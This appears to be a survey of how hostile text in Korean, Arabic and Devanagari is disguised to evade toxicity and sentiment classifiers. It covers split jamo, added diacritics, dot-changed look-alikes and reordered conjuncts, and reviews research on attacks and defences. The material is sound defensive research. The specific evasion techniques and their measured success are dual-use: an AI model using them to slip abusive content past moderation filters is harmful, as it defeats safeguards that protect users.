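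Some apparent judgement errors were actually recovery errors. The researchers counted a message as restored if it was at least 70% similar to the original, even if the disguised word was still wrong. In one case, GPT-5.5 copied 女木又 instead of restoring 女权 ("feminism"), left two other split characters unrestored, and labelled the hostile text benign. Its version was still similar enough to the original to count as restored, so the researchers recorded a judgement error. Checking whether the model had restored the disguised words would separate the two kinds of error more reliably.

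## Korean: letters inside syllable blocks

A writer can take apart any Korean syllable block, because anyone can type its letters separately. Disguising the Chinese word 炸弹 ("bomb") as 火乍弓单 works only because each half of the two original characters also exists as a separate character.

Every block has an initial consonant and a vowel, and some also have a final consonant. Unicode lists 19 initials, 21 vowels and 28 options for the final position (including none), and gives each of the 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks its own code point. A formula calculates the code point from the letters' positions in these lists, counting from 0:

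$$\text{code} = 44032 + (\text{initial} \times 21 + \text{vowel}) \times 28 + \text{final}.$$

In 한 (*han*), ㅎ is initial 18, ㅏ is vowel 0 and ㄴ is final 4. The code is therefore 44032 + (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 54620, which is U+D55C in Unicode's usual notation. Changing any one letter produces a different code point:

| Change to 한 | Result | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 한 (*han*) | 54620 |
| Final ㄴ to ㅁ | 함 (*ham*) | 54632 |
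| Vowel ㅏ to ㅓ | 헌 (*heon*) | 54732 |
| Initial ㅎ to ㄱ | 간 (*gan*) | 44036 |
| Letters typed separately | ㅎㅏㄴ | 12622, 12623, 12596 |

A model that processes whole blocks therefore can't directly detect that 한 and 함 share two letters. Attackers also have more freedom in Korean than in Chinese. Argot had to discard invented Chinese characters because they have no code point, but Unicode has a code point for every block that modern Korean letters can form, even blocks that no ordinary word uses.

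Typing 한 as ㅎㅏㄴ turns one character into three, and three bytes into nine. These letters have different code points from the jamo that join into a block on screen, so they stay apart. None of the four standard normalisation forms turns ㅎㅏㄴ back into 한, because the typed ㄴ has the same code point whether it begins or ends a syllable. A program could follow the rule that Korean typing software uses, where a consonant after a vowel closes the block unless another vowel follows. This would repair ㅎㅏㄴ, but it would also turn 바보ㅋㅋ ("idiot", followed by written laughter) into 바봌ㅋ.

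### Seventeen rules for disguising Korean

For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had experts in Korean linguistics study disguised texts from platforms such as Agoda and Google Maps. They identified 17 obfuscation rules in five categories and used them to build the KOTOX dataset.

| Category | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 한국인 ("Korean person") → 헌쿡인 | One letter in each of the first two blocks |
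| Shape | 멍멍이 ("doggy") → 댕댕이 | ㅁㅓ becomes ㄷㅐ, which has similar strokes |
| Other scripts | 수상해 ("suspicious") → 水상해 | A Chinese character that Koreans read as *su* replaces 수 |
| Order and spacing | 오랜만에 ("after a long time") → 오만랜에 | Two blocks swap places |
| Added symbols | 호갱 ("gullible customer") → 《호갱》 | Brackets surround the word |

Some of the sound rules rely on how Koreans pronounce neighbouring blocks. When one block ends in a consonant and the next begins with a silent ㅇ, speakers pronounce the consonant at the start of the second block. 할아버지 ("grandfather") therefore sounds like 하라버지, and a writer can use the second spelling to disguise the word. A writer can also do the reverse and spell 바보 ("idiot") as 밥오.

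The shape rules can also mix Latin letters with Korean or rotate the text. The letters "OF" can replace 야 in 야구 ("baseball"), and 눈물 ("tears") looks like 룸곡 when turned upside down. A few rules depend on meaning, so they needed a language model, GPT-5 nano. For example, 가지 말고 ("don't go, but") became 돈트 고, which spells the English "don't go" in Korean letters.

Lee and colleagues started from an existing collection of 7,555 pairs, each containing a neutral sentence and a toxic version written by a language model. Three annotators checked every pair, and all three accepted 5,160 of them. The researchers then removed very short sentences and kept only one toxic version of each neutral sentence, leaving 2,294 pairs. They made three altered versions of each pair, using two, three and four randomly chosen rules, for a total of 6,882.

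### Detecting altered text

The researchers fine-tuned three toxicity classifiers on the ordinary sentences, the altered ones or both. Each cell gives F1 out of 100 on ordinary text, then on altered text:

| Training data | HateBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.56, 36.28 | 33.29, 33.61 | 79.28, 56.80 |
| Ordinary text | 76.69, 65.88 | 91.86, 69.98 | 95.06, 53.66 |
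| KOTOX | 77.19, 71.65 | 92.02, 84.97 | 96.30, 89.57 |
| Both | 78.44, 71.32 | 92.68, 86.94 | 96.16, 88.13 |

After training on ordinary text, XLM-R scored 95.06 on ordinary text but 53.66 on altered text, where random guessing would score about 50. Training on KOTOX raised its score on altered text to 89.57 without lowering its score on ordinary text.

The 53.66 may be unreliable, though, because Lee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 27.19 for it across three runs. They also report a standard deviation of 47.56 for the 95.06. Scores cannot exceed 100, so at least one of those two figures is wrong.

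None of the three classifiers was built specifically for Korean. The results table labels HateBERT and RoBERTa as English models, but the paper's appendix describes the RoBERTa classifier as multilingual. HateBERT was trained on English Reddit posts. A detector built for Korean might lose more or less performance when someone disguises the text.

The drop also can't be attributed to jamo changes alone. Each altered text combines two to four rules, usually from more than one category, so a text with a changed vowel might also contain Chinese characters or scrambled syllables. After training on KOTOX, HateBERT misclassified 27% of the texts that included a sound change, compared with 35% of those with changes to order or spacing and 36% of those with added symbols. These groups overlap, but there is no sign that sound changes were the hardest to handle. Sound rules were also the most common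 in the training data, which may have helped the model handle them.

### Changing only the jamo

In *PHISH in MESH*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of jamo changes alone. Their attack, PHISH, replaces one or two letters in a block with letters that sound similar, for example ㄱ (*g*) with ㅋ (*k*). It can also swap final consonants that sound identical in that position, such as ㅅ and ㅌ. The attack chooses blocks at random and uses no other scripts or symbols.

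PHISH was tested on three models pretrained on Korean: BERT, RoBERTa and KcBERT, which learned from online news and comments. All three were then trained on unaltered text to detect offensive comments. In the strongest attack, PHISH changed two letters in 30% of the blocks that had suitable replacements. On the KoLD dataset, this lowered BERT's F1 from 75.1 to 56.6, RoBERTa's from 72.6 to 41.6 and KcBERT's from 77.5 to 69.2. Jamo changes alone can therefore make detection much worse, even in models pretrained on Korean. The attack depends on people still being able to read the result, which seems less certain when two of a block's letters have changed.

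Kim and colleagues suspect that unknown tokens are part of the reason. On the other dataset, K-HATERS, changing one letter in 30% of the blocks raised the rate of unknown tokens from 0.4% to 17.9% for BERT, but only from 0.5% to 4.7% for KcBERT. Unknown tokens can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa had the same ones as BERT and its performance fell far more.

Yu, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Don't be a Fool*, compared separating letters with other disguises that they had seen on Korean websites. These are some of the ways they altered 쓰레기 같은 ("like rubbish"), with the tokens that a Korean BERT received:

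| Change | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 쓰레기 같은 | 쓰레기, 같, 은 |
| Insert a symbol | 쓰@레기 같은 | 쓰, @, 레, 기, 같, 은 |
| Copy a letter into the block before | 쓸레기 같은 | 쓸, 레기, 같, 은 |
| Separate a final consonant | 쓰레기 가ㅌ은 | 쓰레기, 가, ㅌ, 은 |
| Separate a whole block | ㅆㅡ레기 같은 | unknown, 같, 은 |

In the last row, separating just one block made the tokenizer replace the whole word for "rubbish" with an unknown token.

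When Yu and colleagues altered 60% of the words in each comment, BERT's F1 fell from 78.6 to 70.7 with inserted symbols, 70.3 with copied letters and 65.7 with separated letters. They conclude that attacks based on Korean writing are harder to handle than added symbols. The results clearly support this only for separated letters, because copying letters also depends on Korean writing but lowered F1 just 0.4 points more than inserting symbols did.

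Language models can also misread altered jamo. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added simulated typing errors to 35,030 Korean exam questions. They altered between 5% and 25% of the blocks, or of the spaces when testing missing spaces. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a model from the Korean company LG, answered 47.2% of the original questions correctly. Its average accuracy over the five error rates was:

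| Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of letters, separating the block | 41.4% |
| Drop the final consonant | 43.3% |
| Press a neighbouring key | 43.7% |
| Repeat a letter | 45.3% |
| Remove spaces between words | 46.9% |

Missing spaces barely affected any of the four models in the main test. A dropped consonant does more harm, partly because the result can be another real word. For example, 감기 ("a cold") becomes 가기 ("going") when the ㅁ is dropped.

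All the Korean studies described here altered text at random. An attacker who ranked words by importance score would probably need fewer changes to do the same damage.

### Restoring the original text

Lee and colleagues also asked four language models to restore the neutral sentences in KOTOX. They scored the answers with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a restored text shares with the original:

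| Model | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned on KOTOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | – |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better with five examples than the smaller open models did after fine-tuning. Three native speakers, who had to write out each sentence rather than just label it, averaged 82.1 on 500 of the texts, so people could usually recover most of the wording. These readers seem to have been doctoral students who used online communities daily, so other readers might do worse.

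When the fine-tuned Qwen model failed, it usually wrote fluent Korean with the wrong content. In one case, a disguised spelling of 넷플릭스 ("Netflix") ended in the separate letters ㅅㅡ, and the model changed the word to 내부 ("inside"). It often deleted or replaced separated letters instead of joining them, although a short program can join ㅅ and ㅡ into 스 with the Unicode formula. It rarely put scrambled syllables back in order.

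Fine-tuning also helped on 144 real disguised reviews from websites, raising Bllossom's chrF from 15.8 to 30.6 and Qwen's from 11.4 to 22.0. Both fine-tuned models scored lower on these reviews than on KOTOX, even though the rules came from reviews on similar websites.

Ordinary correction software is a poor substitute, as it was for Chinese. Lee and Lee ran their exam questions through KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector, before giving them to the models. KoGEC could repair some stray letters, but it often left a wrong block unchanged if the block was valid. For questions with neighbouring-key errors, correction lowered the accuracy of all four models.

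Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on questions with and without errors, but it did little to make the models less sensitive to errors. For EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, the loss from swapped letters fell only slightly, from 5.8 points to 4.9. For the other three models, the loss grew.

### Comparing the defences

A defender can give the model the letters inside each block, change how a classifier uses its layers, or train it on altered text. The studies used different attacks and datasets, so the scores in this table are comparable only within a row:

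| Defence | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors built from jamo | Inference between sentences, 40% error rate, wrong keys | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| Added pronunciation (BERT) | KoLD, two letters changed in 30% of blocks | 56.6 | 70.9 |
| First and last layers combined (BERT) | Offensive comments, 60% of words altered | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Training on KOTOX (RoBERTa) | KOTOX | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Training on KOTOX (XLM-R) | KOTOX | 53.7 | 89.6 |

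The first row comes from *KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), whose encoder separates every block into three letters, with a placeholder for a missing final consonant. It gives each letter a vector and adjusts these vectors using the surrounding letters. It then adds the initial consonant's vector to the vowel's, combines the result with the final consonant's, and passes one vector per block to an ordinary BERT network. *KOMBO* has a vocabulary of 170 units, compared with 32,000 for a typical subword model. Unlike the sub-character tokenization used for Chinese, it doesn't merge characters that sound the same.

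KOMBO scored higher than the other encoders in the study on three collections of offensive comments:

| Dataset | BERT with jamo | BERT with blocks | BERT with subwords | KOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP! | 77.43 | 79.40 | 79.91 | 81.57 |
| K-MHaS | 75.13 | 76.45 | 76.58 | 77.48 |
| KOLD | 41.95 | 49.12 | 48.91 | 50.42 |

The subword column shows the version that first divides words into meaningful parts. Simply replacing blocks with jamo made BERT worse, so KOMBO's advantage depends on how it combines the letters. But these were ordinary comments, so the scores don't measure how well KOMBO resists an attack.

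KOMBO's typing-error tests are more relevant. At a 40% error rate, KOMBO beat the best other model by 3.5 points when the errors were wrong keys, but fell slightly behind when letters were missing or out of order. This makes sense because a wrong letter leaves the rest of the block intact, while a missing or misplaced one can change how the letters form blocks. KOMBO may therefore help more against attacks that swap in sound-alike letters than against those that separate the letters of a block.

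For the second row, Kim and colleagues used a program to convert text into its pronunciation and added layers that let the detector use both. They trained the detector only on unaltered text. Adding pronunciation raised scores in every test, but it didn't always reduce the drop caused by an attack. KcBERT's score on KoLD, for example, fell 8.3 points without pronunciation and 8.7 with it, although the version with pronunciation started from a higher score.

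Yu and colleagues' method is the simplest. A BERT classifier normally bases its answer on one vector from the last of its 12 layers. Their "first-last pooling" adds the corresponding vector from the first layer, which stays closer to the original tokens:

$$h = h_1 + h_{12}.$$

First-last pooling needs no altered training text and adds no parameters. With 60% of the words altered, it recovered about three of the eleven points that BERT had lost, almost matching KcBERT's 71.3. Taking the largest value in each position across all of KcBERT's layers raised its score to 73.6. But pooling can't recover a word that the tokenizer has replaced with an unknown token, and when the researchers altered words only by separating letters, first-last pooling scored just 68.0.

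Training on altered text brought the largest gains, but the training and test texts were altered using the same 17 rules. Lee and colleagues also trained HateBERT only on texts altered by two rules, to test whether this helped with more heavily altered text. Its F1 on texts altered by four rules rose from 63.0 to 66.3. Training on all the altered texts, which also meant three times as much data, raised it to 72.0.

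## Arabic: optional marks, letter forms and stretched words

An attacker can disguise an Arabic word without changing its letters by adding the short-vowel marks that writers normally omit. For example, كاتب contains the letters *k*, *ā*, *t* and *b*. A small stroke under the *t* makes it كاتِب (*kātib*, "writer"), while a stroke above it makes كاتَب (*kātab*, "he corresponded").

Context usually makes the vowels clear, so marks are rare in most texts. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.3% of words in a sample of news had at least one mark, compared with 53.8% in poetry and 82.6% in children's books. Most modern texts need only nine different marks, which show short vowels and other features such as a doubled consonant or the absence of a vowel.

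Each mark has its own code point, so كاتب has four code points and the fully marked كَاتِب has six. None of the four standard normalisation forms removes the marks. The marks change how a tokenizer splits a word. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.4 tokens for an Arabic word without marks and 6.3 for one with full marks. Only about 10% of the tokens in the two versions of a word appear in both. For Jais 2, a model built for Arabic, the average rises from 1.9 tokens to 10.1. Only five entries in its vocabulary of about 150,000 contain a mark, so its tokenizer often encodes marks as bytes.

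### Dots, letter variants and tatweel

Many Arabic letters share a shape and differ only in their dots. ب (*b*) has one dot below, ت (*t*) has two above and ث (*th*) has three above. Unlike vowel marks, these dots are part of the letter and have no code points of their own. Replacing ت with ب therefore gives the model a different code point, with nothing to show that the two letters look alike, as with the Chinese characters 很 and 狠.

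Other letters have variants that writers often confuse. Alef (ا) can carry a hamza, the sign for a catch in the throat, as in أ and إ. Writers often leave out the hamza. Inoue and colleagues note that this counts as a spelling error, unlike leaving out a vowel mark. At the end of a word, yaa (ي) resembles ى, a form of the long vowel *ā*. Taa marbuta (ة), a common feminine ending, looks like ه (*h*) with two dots.

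Finally, writers can stretch a word with tatweel, a horizontal stroke between joined letters, or by repeating a letter, as in English "sooo". These examples are constructed for illustration:

| Change | Before | After | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add vowel marks | كاتب ("writer") | كَاتِب | 4, then 6 |
| Change the dots | كتاب ("book") | كباب ("kebab") | One of 4 replaced |
| Swap two letters | كتاب ("book") | كاتب ("writer") | Two of 4 swapped |
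| Drop a hamza | أسد ("lion") | اسد | One of 3 replaced |
| Change final yaa | علي ("Ali") | على ("on") | One of 3 replaced |
| Change taa marbuta | مدرسة ("school") | مدرسه | One of 5 replaced |
| Add tatweel | كتاب ("book") | كتـــاب | 4, then 7 |
| Repeat a letter | جميل ("beautiful") | جميييل | 4, then 6 |

### Three attacks on five models

The broadest test of such changes is Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad's *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026). They trained five models on about 16,000 tweets to tell positive from negative. AraBERT had already been trained on formal Arabic, MARBERT on a billion tweets, and CaMeLBERT on a mixture of classical, formal and dialect text. The other two, mBERT and XLM-T, are multilingual.

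One attack added vowel marks and another replaced letters with look-alikes. A third changed spellings to imitate regional pronunciation, for example by writing هو (*huwa*, "he") as هوا. The researchers then retrained the models on attacked texts. Each cell under an attack gives accuracy before this adversarial training, then after it:

| Model | No attack | Added marks | Look-alikes | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
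| AraBERT | 94% | 2%, 23% | 0%, 21% | 91%, 93% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15%, 30% | 17%, 34% | 64%, 78% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45%, 56% | 48%, 57% | 65%, 80% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65%, 73% | 73%, 79% | 80%, 88% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94%, 96% | 86%, 90% | 97%, 99% |

Adding marks that changed 15% of the text, or roughly one mark for every six or seven characters, made AraBERT misclassify about 98% of the texts it had originally classified correctly. The attack barely affected MARBERT, although it changed almost twice as much of the text.

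AraBERT's 2% accuracy is also far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, assuming the test had similar numbers of positive and negative tweets. If the marks had only made the tweets unreadable, AraBERT would still have got many of them right by chance, so the attack probably used the model's answers to find marks that changed the label. Alajmi and colleagues write that their character attacks ignored which characters mattered most, but also that they produced separate altered texts for each model.

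The look-alike attack was about as harmful as added marks, but it changed more of the text, 31% for AraBERT and 45% for MARBERT. It's unclear how many letters this represents. The paper gives a formula that counts a replaced letter as one change, but its discussion suggests that each replacement counted as two, a deletion and an insertion. In that case, the attack on AraBERT replaced about 16% of the letters.

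Of the three attacks, sound-based changes did the least damage to all five models. mBERT's lack of training on dialects can't be the main reason for its losses, although Alajmi and colleagues give that explanation. AraBERT was also trained on formal Arabic and lost only three points, while CaMeLBERT's training data included dialects and it lost 31.

The researchers attacked only a subset of their test set of about 1,080 tweets, probably 115 tweets in the tests with added marks and look-alikes. After adversarial training, all ten accuracies in these two tests match fractions of 115 to two decimal places. AraBERT's 22.61%, for example, is 26 out of 115. AraBERT's accuracy fell too far for sampling error to explain, but MARBERT's improvement under added marks amounts to about two tweets.

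### Would ordinary cleaning remove the marks?

Alajmi and colleagues conclude that character-level changes remain a challenge even after adversarial training. However, a program can delete vowel marks before the text reaches the model, as many Arabic programs already do. The original tweets in this study had no marks, so removing all marks would restore every attacked tweet exactly. AraBERT's accuracy would rise from 2% to its level on those tweets before the attack. Adversarial training raised it only to 23%, lengthened training by 25% to 40%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by a point or two.

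The makers of AraBERT provide such a program, which by default removes tatweel and eight kinds of mark. AUB MIND Lab's *AraBERTv2 / AraGPT2 / AraELECTRA* (2022) recommends running it before training or testing on any dataset. CAMeL Lab's *CAMeLBERT* describes similar cleaning of the text used to pretrain CaMeLBERT. Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi, who made MARBERT, also removed marks in pretraining and in all the experiments reported in *ARBERT & MARBERT* (2021). All three models had therefore learned from text without marks, and their makers' procedures would have removed the marks the attack added.

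Alajmi and colleagues cleaned their tweets before the attack by removing symbols, numbers and emoji and dividing words into stems and endings, then trained the classifiers. The attack altered the cleaned tweets, and the paper mentions no further cleaning before the models classified them. A fair test of the defence would remove the marks after the attack and measure accuracy again. Without that test, the results show what happens when a developer leaves out a recommended step. A developer could easily do so, since one whose own data has no marks may see no reason to remove them.

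A difference in tokenizers may also explain why MARBERT did so well. CAMeL Lab's tokenizer doesn't remove accents, so added marks reach CaMeLBERT unless another program removes them first. Keleg's *Sentence-ALDi / tokenizer_config.json*, a copy of MARBERT's tokenizer settings, turns lower-casing on and leaves accent removal unset. With those settings, BERT tokenizers remove accents, according to Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*. Although Arabic has no capital letters, turning lower-casing on would therefore delete its vowel marks.

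MARBERT may therefore have resisted the attack because it never received most of the marks, not because it had learned to ignore them. This doesn't explain everything, because a model that received none of the marks should have lost no accuracy, but MARBERT lost five points. Printing the tokens each model received would settle the question.

Deleting marks also has to cover every mark an attacker might use. Unicode contains 52 Arabic diacritics, and AraBERT's program removes only eight. It leaves out the dagger alif, a small stroke for a long *ā* that Inoue and colleagues include among the nine common marks. AUB MIND Lab's published code later replaces this character with a space, so it would split a word in two if an attacker added a dagger alif in the middle. Removing every Arabic combining mark would fix this.

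### Changed and swapped letters

Deleting marks does not protect against look-alike letters, which reduced AraBERT's accuracy to zero. An earlier study of these letters, Alshemali and Kalita's *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* (2021), lists 13 groups of letters that learners of Arabic tend to confuse, mostly because they differ by a dot.

Their attack uses importance scores, but misspells each word in turn instead of removing it, and then alters only the top-ranked word. It tries every look-alike for each letter of that word and discards results that appear in either of two Arabic dictionaries. A stronger version replaces two letters in the chosen word. Alshemali and Kalita tested both on 1,280 book reviews and 1,280 news articles:

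| Model | Texts | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Reviews | 80.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| CNN | Reviews | 82.0% | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT | News | 90.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| XLNet | News | 92.1% | 75.0% | 72.5% |

In one review, changing ممتع ("interesting") to مميع made the classifier switch from positive to negative. The review also praised the book's simple style and beautiful ideas, but the classifier apparently relied on that one word. Changing one letter in each of the five most important words, instead of in only the most important one, lowered the LSTM's accuracy only a little further, to 48.4%.

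The news results are more surprising because the articles averaged 275 words, and the other 274 should usually have made the topic clear. The paper doesn't say which version of BERT it used. A version trained mainly on English would have had little exposure to Arabic before it was trained on the news articles, so an Arabic version might be harder to attack.

Some Arabic programs delete marks and also merge letter variants, replacing أ and إ with ا, ى with ي, and ة with ه. This would undo some of the confusions in Alshemali and Kalita's list, but not the dot changes that make up most of it. Merging also makes some different words identical, such as علي ("Ali") and على ("on"). AraBERT's program doesn't merge these letters.

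A defender could also remove the dots and treat ب, ت and ث as one letter. كتاب ("book") and كباب ("kebab") would then be identical input, much as the sound codes for Chinese gave exact homophones the same code. The model would have to tell the two words apart from context, and the developer would have to train it on text without dots. Removing the dots wouldn't help when an attacker swaps letters, since كتاب and كاتب ("writer") contain the same letters in a different order. A spelling corrector might not help either, because both are ordinary words.

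Research on defences is limited. In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work and found only two papers on attacking Arabic text, both by Alshemali and Kalita. The attack in one of them added letters to adjectives so that they no longer agreed with their nouns. Neither paper tested a defence.

### When an alteration changes the meaning

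An added mark can change one word into another even though the letters stay the same. The study by Alajmi and colleagues includes the sentence الصديق هو من يواسيك وقت الضيق ("a friend is the one who comforts you in hard times"). Here من means "who" and is pronounced *man*. A stroke under its first letter makes it *min*, "from", and the sentence no longer makes sense. A reader would probably treat the stroke as a mistake here, but might not in a sentence where both words make sense.

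Changing dots is riskier because readers depend on them even in ordinary text. Changing "book" to "kebab" in a review would change its meaning, and a classifier that responded to the new word wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Alshemali and Kalita reduced this problem by discarding altered words that appeared in their dictionaries. Alajmi and colleagues describe no such filter for their look-alikes.

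Neither study asked people to read the altered texts. Alshemali and Kalita cite research showing that scrambling the letters in English words slows readers by only about 11%, but this doesn't show how well people read Arabic with the wrong dots. Alajmi and colleagues relied on automatic similarity scores from neural models, which the marks may also distort. Their results show how easily the attacked models' answers change, but not how often a reader of the altered text would judge those answers wrong.

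### Large language models and full marks

Inoue and colleagues tested whether marks affect large language models. They gave nine models multiple-choice questions from three Arabic collections, covering school subjects, Arab culture and AI trustworthiness. Each question appeared in three versions: without marks, with the marks its author had used, and with marks on nearly every word. A program added the full marks and got about 89% of words completely right. These are the average scores for five of the models:

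| Model | Tokens per word, without and with full marks | No marks | Original marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4, 6.3 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| ALLaM (7B) | 1.4, 4.0 | 63.5% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 2.4, 7.8 | 60.9% | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| Jais (13B) | 1.9, 9.3 | 59.8% | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.6, 5.8 | 58.3% | 58.4% | 46.0% |

Fully marking the text lowered the nine models' average score from 62.7% to 56.2%. GPT-4o lost less than a point, while Jais and Llama lost about 12. Token counts don't explain these differences well. Llama's tokenizer split marked words into fewer pieces than GPT-4o's or Qwen's, but Llama lost far more. What a model has learned about marked text probably matters too.

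Even the largest of these losses is much smaller than AraBERT's, although the questions had about 3.6 marks per word. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because nobody chose the marks in these questions to cause errors. Most were correct, so they sometimes gave the model useful information. An attacker could add misleading marks and test which ones changed the answer. Inoue and colleagues didn't try this, and since GPT-4o dates from 2024, their results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

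The study helps estimate how much deleting marks would lower scores. Removing the original marks lowered scores by only 0.1 points on average, and by 0.4 points on questions that had contained at least one mark. The largest significant loss among those questions was two points, for Jais on Arab culture. Only one model did significantly better on any collection without the original marks.

Inoue and colleagues conclude that routinely removing the marks may be unnecessary and that models should learn to use them instead. For a filter that has to resist attacks, the small average loss from removal seems worth accepting. The loss could be greater for poetry, religious texts or language lessons, where marks are common and writers may use them to distinguish words such as *kātib* and *kātab*. A platform could classify both the original and the cleaned text, and examine the post more closely if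 the labels differ. Removing vowel signs would be a mistake in Indic scripts, where spelling requires them.

### Stretched words

Researchers have hardly tested elongation as an attack. Neither Alajmi and colleagues nor Alshemali and Kalita test tatweel or repeated letters, although both are easy to type and leave a word readable. The models' preprocessing gives some idea of what such a test might find.

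Tatweel should be the easiest change to undo. It never distinguishes one word from another, so deleting every stroke turns كتـــاب back into كتاب with no loss of meaning. AraBERT's program does this by default, and CAMeL Lab removed tatweel before pretraining. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues don't mention removing it for MARBERT, and the tokenizer setting that deletes vowel marks wouldn't affect it, because Unicode classes tatweel as a letter, not a combining mark. MARBERT may have learned common stretched words from its billion tweets, but an attacker could put the strokes in unusual places. MARBERT, which resisted added marks best, may therefore be more vulnerable to tatweel than AraBERT with its recommended cleaning.

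Repeated letters are harder to remove safely. When a letter occurs more than twice in a row, AraBERT's program cuts it to two, so جميييل ("beautiful") becomes جمييل, which still has an extra ي. Cutting every repetition to one letter would repair this word but damage others, such as ممتع ("interesting"), which correctly begins with two of the same letter. A better program could check which of the two spellings is in a dictionary. An attacker could also double a letter, which AraBERT's program would leave unchanged.

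## Devanagari and related scripts: vowel signs and joined consonants

Deleting the vowel marks does little harm to Arabic but would ruin a text in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Marathi and several other languages. Without its marks, पुस्तक (*pustak*, "book") becomes पसतक, which reads as *pasatak* and isn't a word. The tokenizer setting that may have protected MARBERT would delete both marks in पुस्तक, because Unicode puts them in the same class as accents. Since a defender has to keep the marks, an attacker can replace one with another that sounds similar.

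### How the letters combine

A vowel sign replaces a consonant's built-in short *a*, turning क (*ka*) into कि (*ki*) or, with a long vowel, की (*kī*). A vowel with no consonant before it has a letter of its own, such as इ (*i*) or ई (*ī*).

To cancel the built-in vowel, a writer adds a virama, the small stroke in स्. When another consonant follows, the font usually hides the stroke and joins the two letters into a conjunct. The middle of पुस्तक is a conjunct of स (*sa*) and त (*ta*), which together make स्त (*sta*). (Hindi speakers drop the built-in vowel at the end of a word, so the last letter is just *k*.)

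| Text | Code points |
|---|---|
| कि (*ki*) | U+0915, U+093F |
| की (*kī*) | U+0915, U+0940 |
| स्त (*sta*), as in पुस्तक | U+0938, U+094D, U+0924 |
| त्स (*tsa*), as in the misspelling पुत्सक | U+0924, U+094D, U+0938 |

Swapping the two consonants of the conjunct leaves the same three code points, with the virama (U+094D) still in the middle. The result is another valid conjunct, so none of the standard normalisation forms would undo the swap, and they wouldn't turn की back into कि either.

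### Changes based on sound and shape

*Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) tested changes like these in 12 Indian languages written in nine scripts. The attack ranks words by importance score, then replaces one character in each word it alters. The table shows the five kinds of change. The sibilant and conjunct examples were constructed for illustration.

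| Change | Based on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short vowel for long, or the reverse | Sound | Bengali করেনি (*karēni*, "did not do") → করেনী (*karēnī*) |
| Consonant made at the same place in the mouth | Sound | Bengali কখনো (*kakhanō*, "ever") → খখনো (*khakhanō*) |
| One sibilant for another | Sound | Hindi शहर (*śahar*, "city") → सहर (*sahar*) |
| Look-alike letter | Shape | Hindi बेकार (*bekār*, "useless") → वेकार (*vekār*) |
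| Reordered conjunct | Shape | Hindi पुस्तक (*pustak*) → पुत्सक (*putsak*) |

The second kind follows the traditional order of Indian alphabets, which groups consonants by where the mouth makes them. क (*ka*), ख (*kha*), ग (*ga*) and घ (*gha*) all come from the back of the mouth. Adding a puff of breath to *ka* gives *kha*, adding voice gives *ga*, and adding both gives *gha*.

In Devanagari, ब (*ba*) looks like व (*va*) with a line through its loop. Ghosh and colleagues report that in a review calling something "the worst book ever", replacing बेकार with वेकार changed the classifier's answer from 99.35% negative to 87.95% positive. बेकार was the only word expressing criticism in the sentence, and वेकार isn't a Hindi word.

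Some look-alikes are digits, such as the Gujarati ૨ (2), which closely resembles the letter ર (*ra*). Replacing the letter with the digit in ગરમ ("hot") changed a model's output, so that it no longer classified two sentences about drinking lemon water as having the same meaning. This works much like the zero in "fo0lish", and a program that looks for digits inside words could catch it.

### Results on reviews

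Ghosh and colleagues attacked four encoders. IndicBERT and MuRIL are designed for Indian languages, while XLM-R and mBERT cover languages from around the world. For comparison, they also replaced vowels with random vowels and consonants with random consonants. Each cell gives accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, averaged over the languages, and then the share of words changed:

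| Model | No attack | Random | Sound | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT | 93.7% | 19.4%, 17% | 27.6%, 18% | 46.2%, 17% |
| MuRIL | 85.5% | 10.1%, 11% | 18.9%, 12% | 23.4%, 12% |
| XLM-R | 81.4% | 17.6%, 10% | 23.7%, 10% | 37.3%, 10% |
| mBERT | 63.6% | 8.2%, 8% | 15.0%, 8% | 20.8%, 7% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models with higher accuracy before the attack were generally more robust, but the evidence is mixed. The sound-based attack caused errors on 71% of the reviews that IndicBERT and XLM-R had each labelled correctly, compared with 76% for mBERT and 78% for MuRIL, although MuRIL had started with the second-highest accuracy. IndicBERT's clearest advantage is that the attack had to change more of the words in each review.

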